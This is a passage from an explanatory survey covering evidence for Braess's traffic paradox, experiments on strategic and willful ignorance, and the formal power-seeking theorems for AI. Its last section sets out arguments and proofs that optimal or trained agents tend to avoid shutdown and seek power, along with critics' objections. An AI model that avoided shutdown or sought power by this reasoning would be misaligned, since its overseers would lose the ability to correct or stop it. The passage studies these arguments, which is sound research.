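To show that the paradox occurred in a city, researchers would need travel times for the same trips before and after a road opened or closed, once drivers had adjusted. The number of drivers would also have to stay about the same, or the researchers would have to correct for the change. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a post by the transport modeling company Veitch Lister, explains that Braess's example has a fixed number of drivers, who change routes. In real cities, new capacity can also lead people to travel at busier times, choose more distant destinations or drive instead of taking a train. Closing a road can have the opposite effect, so traffic may improve because some car trips disappear.

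The Stuttgart case comes from a remark by Knödel, which Murchland repeated in a 1970 article on the paradox. In Gisches and Rapoport's account, major road improvements in the city center failed to bring the expected benefits. This does not show that the roads made trips longer. A road can save drivers some time and still fall short of expectations, because it attracts new traffic or because planners overestimated its benefits. The account includes no travel times, so it is consistent with the paradox but does not establish that it occurred.

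New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day on April 22, 1990. The *New York Times* later ran the headline "What if they closed 42nd Street and nobody noticed?" Peter Debney (2018), in a post on Braess' paradox for the software company Oasys, writes that traffic improved. But the closure fell on a Sunday, and people who knew about it could have stayed away or taken the subway. One day is also very little time for drivers to settle into a new equilibrium, since even 18 people in a tiny laboratory network needed many rounds. The city managed without the street that day, but this doesn't show that the street normally made trips longer.

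Seoul is a more interesting case because it removed a road permanently. According to Debney, traffic improved in 1999 when the city closed one of three main tunnels for maintenance, and improved again after planners removed the Cheonggyecheon expressway, a motorway into the center. The expressway came down between 2003 and 2005, and in 2004 the city also reorganized its bus network, adding central bus lanes and fares that covered transfers. Better buses could have drawn people out of their cars, and drivers could have changed their destinations or stopped making some trips. Debney gives no travel times or trip counts that would separate these effects from rerouting. The improvement supports removing the expressway whatever the cause, but it doesn't establish that the cause was the Braess paradox.

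Later papers often present these cases as settled examples. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper on a road-planning tool, states that the paradox has been found in Seoul, New York and Stuttgart and refers readers to Wikipedia. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes it as "observed empirically" in New York, Boston and Seoul, but the well-known Boston result comes from a simulation. Gisches and Rapoport more accurately describe the field evidence as mostly anecdotal.

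### Simulated traffic in Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) ran the Boston simulation in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They took the main roads and lane counts from Google Maps and calculated where traffic would settle if everyone drove from Harvard Square to Boston Common by the fastest route. Then they closed one road at a time and recalculated. They did the same for one trip in London and one in New York.

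| | Road links in the model | Vehicles per hour | Links whose closure shortens trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 246 | 10,000 | 6 |
| **London** | 217 | 10,000 | 7 |
| **New York** | 319 | 18,000 | 12 |

Between 2% and 4% of the links were therefore harmful, while most of the others in Boston made trips longer when closed. Total travel time in equilibrium peaked at 30% above the lowest possible total in Boston, 24% in London and 28% in New York. Those figures measure all the time drivers lose by choosing routes selfishly, and closing a single road recovers at most part of it.

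The road layouts are real, but the traffic is not. Youn and colleagues assumed the same speed limit on every Boston road and used a standard type of delay formula:

travel time = empty-road time × [1 + 0.2 × (traffic / capacity)¹⁰]

Driving on a road at capacity takes 20% longer than when it is empty, and at one and a half times capacity it takes more than 12 times as long. Because delays rise so steeply, small changes in routes can have large effects, and the one-third limit for linear delays doesn't apply. The Boston test also used the traffic volume at which selfish routing was most wasteful. Youn and colleagues note that the harmful links could be different for other starting points and destinations. A link that slows the trip from Harvard Square might help people making other trips, so closing all six might not help Boston as a whole.

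Fisk and Pallottino's 1981 examples from Winnipeg, which Gisches and Rapoport also cite, likewise come from a model of the city's roads. Such models can identify roads worth testing, but a city would have to close one and measure the result to check the prediction. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, came closer to real conditions by using traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to estimate where people were traveling and how they chose routes. They used this model to estimate how much time selfish routing wastes, but they still had to calculate a better traffic pattern that nobody had observed.

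### How often extra roads do harm

The laboratory results show that people can learn to play the Braess equilibrium and keep playing it. The researchers knew every cost, kept the number of drivers fixed and changed only the network, so the added links must have caused the losses. But they also chose costs and group sizes that would produce the paradox. With 10 drivers instead of 18, the link in the 2009 experiment would have cut travel costs from 260 to 200. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how many real roads are harmful. The players also couldn't travel at another time, take a train or stay at home, as people in a real city can.

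Estimates for real networks suggest that the problem depends strongly on how busy the roads are. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports that the Boston, London and New York results show no inefficiency in light traffic, varying amounts in moderate traffic and almost none in very heavy traffic. The same road may therefore be harmful at one time of day and useful at another.

If demand stays fixed, closing roads in Singapore could save at most 10% to 18% of total travel time. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives an upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the ratio of total travel time there to the lowest possible total, and no set of closures can bring the total below that minimum. The saving would probably be smaller, since the true ratio is below the bound and closing roads rarely produces the best possible traffic pattern.

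Steinberg and Zangwill concluded from theory that a new route is about as likely to hurt as to help, but in the city simulations only a few links in a hundred did harm. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the theory depends on assumptions about the added route and the simulations tested existing roads for a single trip. On present evidence, harmful roads probably exist in many congested cities but are a small minority, and each usually causes only a modest delay. Planners have good reason to check for the paradox before building a link between two crowded roads, but little reason to expect it from new roads in general.

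## Models and experiments on choosing not to know

A seller has an item that is equally likely to be bad or good. A bad item is worth 0 to her and 2 to a buyer, and a good one is worth 10 to her and 14 to him. The buyer values it more either way, so both can gain from trading, and we assume they split the expected gain equally. If neither knows the quality, the item is worth 5 on average to her and 8 to him, so they trade at 6.5 and each expects to gain 1.5.

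Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller has had the item appraised, but she can't prove the result to him. She won't sell a good item for less than 10, and he won't pay 10 for an item that is worth 8 to him on average. If she accepts a lower price, he can infer that the item is bad. So a bad item sells for 1, and each of them gains 1, but a good item doesn't sell. On average each gains only 0.5.

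If the buyer didn't know about the appraisal, he would still agree to pay 6.5. The seller would then sell a bad item for a gain of 6.5 and keep a good one, for an average gain of 3.25. The appraisal therefore has a direct effect of +1.75 and a reaction effect of −2.75. The seller should turn down even a free appraisal if the buyer can see her do it. If he can't, turning it down doesn't help her, because he will expect her to have had the item appraised.

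She loses only because she knows something she can't credibly share, so the loss would also disappear if she could show him the result. A bad item would then sell for 1 and a good one for 12, and he and she would each again gain 1.5 on average.

### Customers, employers and shoppers who gain by knowing less

Ignorance can also help by changing what someone else does before bargaining starts. Economists call it hold-up when one party pays for an investment and the other then captures the benefit through bargaining. Suppose a customer values a part at 20, and a supplier can make it for 12. If the supplier first spends 2 on equipment, her production cost falls to either 4 or 10, with equal probability. The customer then makes one offer, which the supplier can accept or refuse.

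If he can see her production cost, he offers exactly that amount. She would never recover the 2 she spent on equipment, so she doesn't invest, and he pays 12 and gains 8. If he can't see her cost, his best offer to a supplier who has invested is 10, which she accepts at either cost. Her average margin of 3 is enough to pay for the equipment, so she invests and he gains 10. Seeing her cost would save him 3 on average if she still invested, but he loses 5 because she doesn't, which leaves him 2 worse off.

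Similar reasoning applies to threats in models of arm's-length contracting. An employer warns a contractor that it will replace him if his project fails. If the employer investigates a failure and finds that he is able but didn't try, it will want to keep him because an able contractor is useful for future projects. He can foresee this, so the warning has little effect. An employer that sees only the result will take failure as a sign of low ability and replace him, which gives him a reason to work hard.

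A shopper may get a better price by learning only part of what there is to know about a product. Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 to her and costs the shop nothing to supply. If the shop knows that she has learned the value, it charges 10, because that earns it 5 on average and charging 4 earns it only 4. She then gains nothing. If she has learned nothing, the shop charges her average value of 7, and she still gains nothing. But suppose she takes a test that detects a high value 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the product is worth 5 to her on average. The shop now earns the most by charging 5, a price at which she always buys. She gains 5 whenever the test is positive, or 2 on average.

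In all these cases, ignorance helps the player only if the other side knows about it. According to *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers*, union leaders may even avoid meeting their members during a strike to convince management that only a better offer will end it.

### Do people choose ignorance when it pays?

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with a game in which two players divide 100 points. Player A demands some of the points, and then player B does. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. If A knows that B will see A's demand, A can ask for 99, because B's best reply is then to ask for 1. If A knows that B won't see it, an even split is the obvious outcome. B should therefore choose not to look when A can observe that choice, and should look when A can't.

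Students in Copenhagen played 15 rounds, always in the same role but with changing partners. The table shows averages over all the rounds.

| | B players who chose not to look | B's earnings without looking | B's earnings after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees B's choice** | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| **A doesn't see B's choice** | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |

A demanded an average of 49.6 when B visibly chose not to look, compared with 63.3 when B chose to look. When A couldn't see the choice, A demanded about 60, so B players who demanded half without looking often got nothing.

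Players chose for themselves whether to look, so part of the gap in earnings could reflect differences between those who looked and those who didn't. But having the choice did help B players. Those who could visibly choose earned about 42 on average across both groups, compared with 34.6 in a separate version of the game where B always saw A's demand.

B players learned to choose visible ignorance over time. Fewer than 40% chose it in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end. They were more likely to choose it if it had paid well in earlier rounds. When A couldn't see the choice, most B players looked from the start, as the theory predicts.

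People without that experience may choose information that hurts them. *When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2008) reports on auctions run in Berkeley. Two bidders submitted secret bids, and the higher bidder won and paid their own bid. The two usually valued the item at similar amounts. A bidder who knows that a rival values the item almost as highly has to bid close to its full value to win. Profits averaged 5.91 when both bidders saw both valuations and 8.04 when each saw only their own.

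Before bidding, 72 of the 105 participants chose the version with public valuations, although the paper's abstract gives the share as about half. The other 33, or 31%, preferred less information, which is close to the share in the first round in Copenhagen. In the auction, however, participants were choosing what both bidders would know, so they were choosing between two sets of rules. People who disliked bets with unknown odds were more likely to want the valuations made public, so some may have valued the information for its own sake.

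### Ignorance of what an offer does to the other person

In the Copenhagen game, player B avoided learning what player A had done. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), proposers could avoid learning how their own offer would affect the responder. Each proposer in the Cologne experiment offered either option A, which gave the proposer €6, or option B, which gave the proposer €4. In one state, the responder got €1 from option A and €5 from option B. In the other state, which was equally likely, the responder's amounts were reversed. The responder knew the state and could accept or reject the offer. If the responder rejected it, both got nothing.

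The table shows how many responders would accept option A in the state where the players' interests conflict. Looking was free in every version that allowed it.

| | Proposers who chose ignorance | Acceptance if the proposer knew | Acceptance if the proposer didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer always knows** | no choice | 69% | – |
| **Proposer never knows** | no choice | – | 94% |
| **Proposer chooses, responder is told what the proposer knew** | 24% | 40% | 58% |
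| **The same, but attempts to look fail half the time** | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| **Proposer chooses, responder isn't told** | 12% | 50% (responder can't tell) | 50% (responder can't tell) |

Proposers who had no choice but to remain ignorant of the state earned an average of €5.69, compared with €5.19 for those who always knew it. Responders who cared only about money would have accepted every offer, so ignorance helped only because responders rejected offers they considered deliberately unfair.

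Deliberate ignorance helped much less. Responders nearly always accepted option A when it suited them too. A proposer who cared only about money could therefore look, offer A in that state and B in the other, and earn about (6 + 4)/2 = €5 on average. An ignorant proposer who always offers A earns about

3 + 3a

where a is the share of responders who accept A when interests conflict. This is more than €5 only if a is above two-thirds. When responders knew that the ignorance was deliberate, a was 58%, so a proposer should have expected €4.75 from staying ignorant and would have done better to look. When a failed attempt to look could explain the ignorance, a was 68%, and the two choices were about equally good.

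The proposers' choices were partly meant to influence the responders. Of the 23 who chose ignorance when responders could see it, 19 believed that an ignorant proposer's unfavorable offer would be accepted, compared with only 26 of the 72 who looked. The share choosing ignorance fell from 24% to 12% when responders couldn't see it, but only 32 proposers played that version, so the drop could be due to chance. Staying ignorant in that version couldn't improve the responder's reaction, because the responder didn't know about it.

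### Moral wiggle room

Conrads and Irlenbusch adapted their payoffs from an experiment on generosity in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player, the dictator, chooses between two options, and the other, the recipient, has to accept the result. In each cell below, the first number is the dictator's payoff in dollars and the second is the recipient's.

| | Conflicting interests | Aligned interests |
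|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| **Option B** | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

In the baseline version, dictators knew that interests conflicted, and 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. In the hidden-information version, dictators saw only their own payoffs and knew that the two cases were equally likely. They could click a button for free to find out which case they were in. Overall, 44% never clicked.

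When interests conflicted in this version, 37% of dictators chose B, half the baseline share. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same main title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that among these dictators, 75% of those who looked chose B and all of those who didn't look chose A.

Good's theorem helps to show why this result is surprising. Suppose a dictator's utility is their own payoff plus w times the recipient's. In the baseline they choose B if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, which means that w is above 1/4. In the hidden version, choosing A without looking gives 6 + 3w on average. Looking and then choosing B only when interests conflict gives

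(5 + 5w)/2 + (6 + 5w)/2 = 5.5 + 5w

Looking is therefore worth at least 2w − 0.5, which is positive whenever w is above 1/4. Anyone who would choose B in the baseline for the recipient's sake should look. So at most 26%, the share who chose A in the baseline, had no reason to look, but 44% didn't look.

Suppose instead that a dictator cares only about money, except that knowingly choosing the unfair division causes guilt worth more than $1. This dictator also chooses B in the baseline. But they get $6 by choosing A without looking and an average of $5.50 by looking, so they prefer not to know. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that looking doesn't change the outcomes of the acts. Here, looking adds guilt to choosing A when A is unfair.

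Dana, Weber and Kuang tested two other sources of wiggle room. In one version, two dictators chose together, and the recipient got the low payoff only if both chose the selfish option. Each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than in the baseline, as Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes. In the other, the computer sometimes made the choice, so a recipient who got $1 couldn't be sure the dictator was responsible. Dictators were less generous in all three versions. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

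### How common it is

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 comparisons of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

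That drop is substantial, but less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment. The original rate of ignorance was typical, though. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of later work, pooled 14 published studies that used the hidden-information game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, with rates ranging from 16% to 73%. The review also cites studies that found no effect, including one in Norway and others on donations and trust games.

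Many people who avoid information might have been selfish even with it. Conrads and Irlenbusch asked 23 proposers who had stayed ignorant what they would have offered had they known that interests conflicted. Twelve said option A, the selfish one, while only 3 of the 35 proposers who had looked and found a conflict offered it. The 23 proposers' answers are weak evidence because they were hypothetical. Differences between people who choose ignorance and people who don't wouldn't bias the 15.6-point estimate, because it compares everyone who could avoid the information with everyone who received it.

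### Laziness, other people's opinions and self-image

Some participants may stay ignorant only because they don't bother to click. Larson and Capra tested this by replacing the computer with paper folders. A dictator had to open either a folder that revealed the recipient's payoffs or one that didn't, so both choices took the same effort and time. Even so, 53% chose not to know. When interests conflicted, 22% chose B, compared with 78% in their baseline. The study had only 54 participants, half of them dictators, so its percentages are rough, but laziness doesn't easily explain the result.

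Inattention is harder to rule out. Grossman and Hua describe a 2023 study by Christine Exley and Judd Kessler that added a control condition in which image concerns could play no role. Some people still avoided the information, and Exley and Kessler concluded that image concerns explain part of the avoidance but inattention and other factors also matter a great deal. The rate of 40% to 45% therefore overstates how many people deliberately look for an excuse.

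The default also affects how many people choose ignorance. In a 2014 experiment by Zachary Grossman, ignorance was most common when people stayed ignorant unless they acted, less common when they had to choose, and least common when they would see the information unless they declined it. Not asking for information seems to work better as an excuse for selfishness than declining it. Laziness would also produce this pattern, but Grossman and Hua point out that people readily click past the same default of ignorance when it no longer gives them an excuse.

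*The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2019) found that people were willing to pay significant amounts to avoid morally relevant information, using morally neutral choices for comparison. A lazy or inattentive person wouldn't pay to stay ignorant. But demand for ignorance changed by about 50 percent when a small financial incentive switched between favoring ignorance and favoring information, so many people want ignorance as an excuse only if it costs them almost nothing.

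We can separate concern about other people from concern about oneself by testing whether people still choose ignorance when nobody can find out. In the Copenhagen experiment, 18% of players avoided looking when the other player couldn't see it, and 71% did when the other player could. Most of that ignorance was a rational response to how the other player would react. Larson and Capra hid each dictator's choice from both the recipients and the experimenters, and about half of the dictators still avoided the information. These dictators had no reaction to fear or exploit, so their choice must reflect something about themselves, such as wanting to avoid guilt or to keep thinking of themselves as fair. Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a positive self-image.

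A person can have both motives at once. Grossman and Hua cite a 2014 experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber as evidence that ignorance can protect people from blame, so someone who expects punishment has a strategic reason to avoid knowing as well as a personal one. Willful ignorance can also be unselfish. A few people avoid finding out what generosity will cost them, apparently so that they won't be tempted to be less generous, though Grossman and Hua describe this as rare and fragile.

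Preferences about oneself can make one person's ignorance depend on another's. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) models people who get pleasure or distress from anticipating their own future, and who may avoid useful information because it could bring bad news. For example, if one partner in a failing business ignores the accounts, the other's prospects get worse and the accounts become more painful to read. The second partner may then ignore them too, even though neither is trying to influence the other.

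### How courts treat deliberate ignorance

Many crimes require that the defendant knew some fact, such as what was in a suitcase. Taken literally, this requirement would let couriers avoid conviction by never looking inside. Courts in the United States and some other countries therefore treat deliberate ignorance, often called willful blindness, as knowledge in many cases.

Punishing deliberate ignorance changes the value of information. Suppose a courier earns 10 for carrying a suitcase that has a 60% chance of containing drugs, and knowingly carrying drugs has an expected penalty of 30. If the law punishes only actual knowledge, the courier gets 10 by not looking. Looking and refusing to carry drugs gives an average of only 0.4 × 10 = 4, so looking is worth −6. If courts punish deliberate ignorance in the same way as knowledge, carrying the suitcase without looking gives 10 − 0.6 × 30 =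 −8. A courier who couldn't look would then refuse the job and get 0, so looking is worth 4.

The US Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness in Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is very likely to be true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Court held that this was enough to count as knowledge.

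Under this test, careless people who never suspected anything are not willfully blind. Most of the dictators who stayed ignorant probably aren't either, since they faced only a 50% chance of a conflict and merely failed to click a button. The law also removes only the advantage that ignorance gives against other people. Someone who avoids the facts to protect their self-image still has that motive, though the threat of punishment may outweigh it.

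## The power-seeking theorems for AI and how they are proved

The formal arguments that AI systems will seek power again involve a single decision-maker, and they extend the menu result from one goal to many. If a larger menu never hurts an ideal lone agent, whatever its goal, then even people who don't know that goal may be able to predict that the agent will favor positions with more options.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

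Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. For example, a system that calculates digits of π and one that makes paperclips will both achieve more if they keep running, keep their present goals and acquire resources. Bostrom combined this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Together they imply that some of a highly intelligent system's behavior may be predictable even if nobody can tell what its final goal will be.

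Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), applies this to power and argues that AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems sharing the evolutionary history that may explain why humans want power. To argue that this tendency would lead to catastrophe, Tarsney adds the premises that developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have trained it out, and that a system with superhuman abilities would be dangerous if it sought power.

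Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals (Goal Realization), that many agents would pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because most people also care about others and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems mostly concern the first two.

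### States, visits and POWER

Turner and colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action for every state. The agent's goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

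In the main example, the agent first makes a choice that it can't undo. It can shut down permanently. It can enter the right-hand room, which has two places, and stay in either. Or it can enter the left-hand room, which also has two places, but it can stay in one and must leave the other immediately.

A policy's visit distribution, f, records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. If γ is 0.9, an agent that has shut down makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to the shutdown state. To find the value of a policy, we multiply the visits to each state x by its reward and add up the results:

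V = Σₓ f(x) R(x)

Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions that the agent can bring about from state s. This set is the agent's menu, and V\*(s) is the highest value of any distribution in it.

POWER averages V\* over many goals, with two adjustments. It leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

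POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutting down, the agent gets the same reward r at every later step. These rewards total γr/(1 − γ), which is rescaled to r, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. In the right-hand room, the agent can spend every later step in whichever place has the higher reward. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so each place has a POWER of 2/3. The place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can visit the other place only every second step.

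### Why most goals favor the larger menu

These figures depend on which goals we average over. If the agent were certain to want only the shutdown state, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each goal with its shuffled versions, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player will either die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four, so staying alive is best for twice as many goals as dying is.

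The general proof compares two states, a and b, where F(b) contains a relabeled copy of F(a). This means that by swapping some pairs of states, which we can call φ, we can turn every visit distribution available from a into one available from b. For example, a could be the shutdown state and b a place in the right-hand room. Suppose a goal R favors a, so that V\*(a) is higher than V\*(b), and let φR be the same goal with the rewards swapped in the same way. With the goal written as a subscript,

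V\*\_φR(b) ≥ V\*\_R(a) > V\*\_R(b) ≥ V\*\_φR(a)

The middle inequality is our assumption that R favors a. The other two follow from the menu result:

- Under the swapped rewards, the copies of a's visit distributions are worth exactly what the originals were worth under R. All these copies are on b's menu, so the best item there is worth at least as much as a's best item was under R.
- Under the swapped rewards, a's own visit distributions are worth what their copies are worth under R. Since b's menu contains those copies, a's best item is now worth no more than b's best item was under R.

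So whenever a goal favors a, its swapped version favors b. Different goals have different swapped versions, so at least as many shuffled versions of any goal favor b as favor a. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that b can't lose. They prove the same result for POWER by shuffling whole probability distributions over goals instead of single goals.

Another theorem concerns actions. When an agent chooses between going left and going right, and can enter the region on each side only by choosing it now, going right is optimal for at least as many shuffled goals as going left if the right region contains a copy of the left one. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, avoiding a given final state is optimal for most goals if there are at least two others where it could settle. Shutdown is one such state, so avoiding it is optimal for most goals.

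An action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. In one example, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The state with more POWER offers one additional long-run outcome, but going there is a detour for an agent that prefers one of the others. With randomly drawn rewards, moving to the state with less POWER is optimal two-thirds of the time.

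### Agents that are not optimal, and agents after training

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability, the condition that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose we can shuffle each setting that leads to a small set of outcomes in n ways, and each shuffle produces a different setting that leads to a larger set. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

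The retargetability condition excludes a player that dies whatever its settings are. It also excludes some weak learners, such as DQN, a learning method that never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the rewards therefore couldn't redirect it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

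Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how training affects the result. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that in a new situation where the agent can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

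Turner and colleagues' theorems assume rewards that add up over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and lets the agent have any utilities over the final outcomes of a decision tree. At each position in the tree, the agent can choose from a set of lotteries (probability distributions over those outcomes).

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no range of utilities has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The agent maximizes expected utility, expects to keep doing so with the same utilities, and chooses at random when options tie. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption and doubts a common argument that sufficiently optimized agents must satisfy it.

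The first four propositions compare two positions, X and Y, using different definitions of power.

| Proposition | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Inclusion** | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | is more likely to choose X |
| **2. Interiority** | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, away from its boundary | almost certainly chooses X |
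| **3. Permuted inclusion** | X offers a relabeled copy of Y's lotteries and at least one more | is at least as likely to choose X |
| **4. Permuted interiority** | A relabeled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's set | is more likely to choose X |

In Proposition 1, the menu result implies that no agent strictly prefers Y. Some agents strictly prefer X because, for each lottery that X adds, some utility function ranks it above all of Y's. This follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, which also gave the converse of Blackwell's theorem. The remaining agents are indifferent and choose at random. For example, if Y offers only a cherry and X offers a cherry or an apple, half of all random agents prefer the apple and choose X. The other half are indifferent and choose X half the time, so a random agent chooses X with probability 3/4.

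For Proposition 2, suppose there are three outcomes. The agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50% at Y or 60% at X, with the other two equally likely. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better at X. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, its best expected utility is 0.7 at X and 0.625 at Y.

Proposition 3 combines the menu result with symmetry, as Turner and colleagues' proof does. Relabeling the outcomes doesn't change how attractive a set of lotteries is to a random agent, and adding lotteries to the relabeled set can't lower its highest expected utility. But the added lotteries may not make the set more likely to be chosen. Suppose Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's lottery into one of X's, so X gives more power.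 Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses Y, and one with the opposite preference chooses X, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

Proposition 4 breaks this kind of tie. Some agents slightly prefer Y to its relabeled copy. The copy lies strictly inside X's set, so X also offers these agents something better than the copy. If their preference for Y is slight enough, they prefer X's best lottery to Y's.

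Tarsney applies these results to several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, which Tarsney links to Good's theorem. A surviving agent has at least as many lotteries available as a destroyed one if doing nothing would give it the same lottery as being destroyed. The case for resources is weaker because, as Tarsney acknowledges, assuming that money or computing power helps with every possible end requires a lot of idealization.

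### Why power cannot rank every choice

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the four definitions often fail to rank them. Proposition 5 shows that no definition can rank every choice and still predict what random agents tend to choose.

Suppose there are four outcomes. At one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. At another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility for two kinds of agent.

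| | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. In both cases, each outcome is equally likely to be the special one. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and Tarsney's three conditions don't settle that. Any complete ranking of the positions, even one that ranks them equal, would be wrong for some distributions of goals. Blackwell's order is incomplete for a similar reason.

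### Whether the result is trivial

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow warns that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Birthday candles are useful in the same sense if getting them requires giving nothing up, but this gives us no reason to expect AI systems to collect them.

Tarsney replies that simple results can still have consequences. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will take some risk to reach it. In the three-outcome example, the agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 would accept up to about an 11% risk of the worst outcome to reach X instead of Y. This answers the charge that the propositions are empty, but it doesn't establish how large a risk real systems would accept. Tarsney leaves such estimates to later work because they require more specific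 assumptions about the agent's goals and the downsides of seeking power.

Gallow also distinguishes the value of having power from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Larger menus can themselves have drawbacks, since they take longer to think through and may cause resentment. An agent that faces these drawbacks lacks free disposal, so the menu result doesn't apply to it.

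Another disagreement concerns what counts as the same outcome. In Gallow's main model, the agent can care about how an outcome comes about, so no outcome of one act is also an outcome of another. For example, an agent that most wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to seize resources. In this model, Propositions 1 and 2 never apply to a choice between two acts, because neither act's set of lotteries contains the other's, though permuted inclusion may still hold. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh the benefits, but points out that an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent.

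Gallow finds some biases even when the agent's desires are random. In a single decision between two acts, each is equally likely to be better. With more acts, and with desires drawn from a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility averages over several outcomes, while an act whose result is certain can be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best act. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that leave more choices for later, in line with Turner and colleagues' results, but doesn't equate this with seeking power in the ordinary sense. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe.

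### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad first objects that the theorems support a different premise from the one the argument needs. They suggest that an agent will often avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but they don't show that a system would try this. An agent might keep its options open to save whales or benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation from their theorems.

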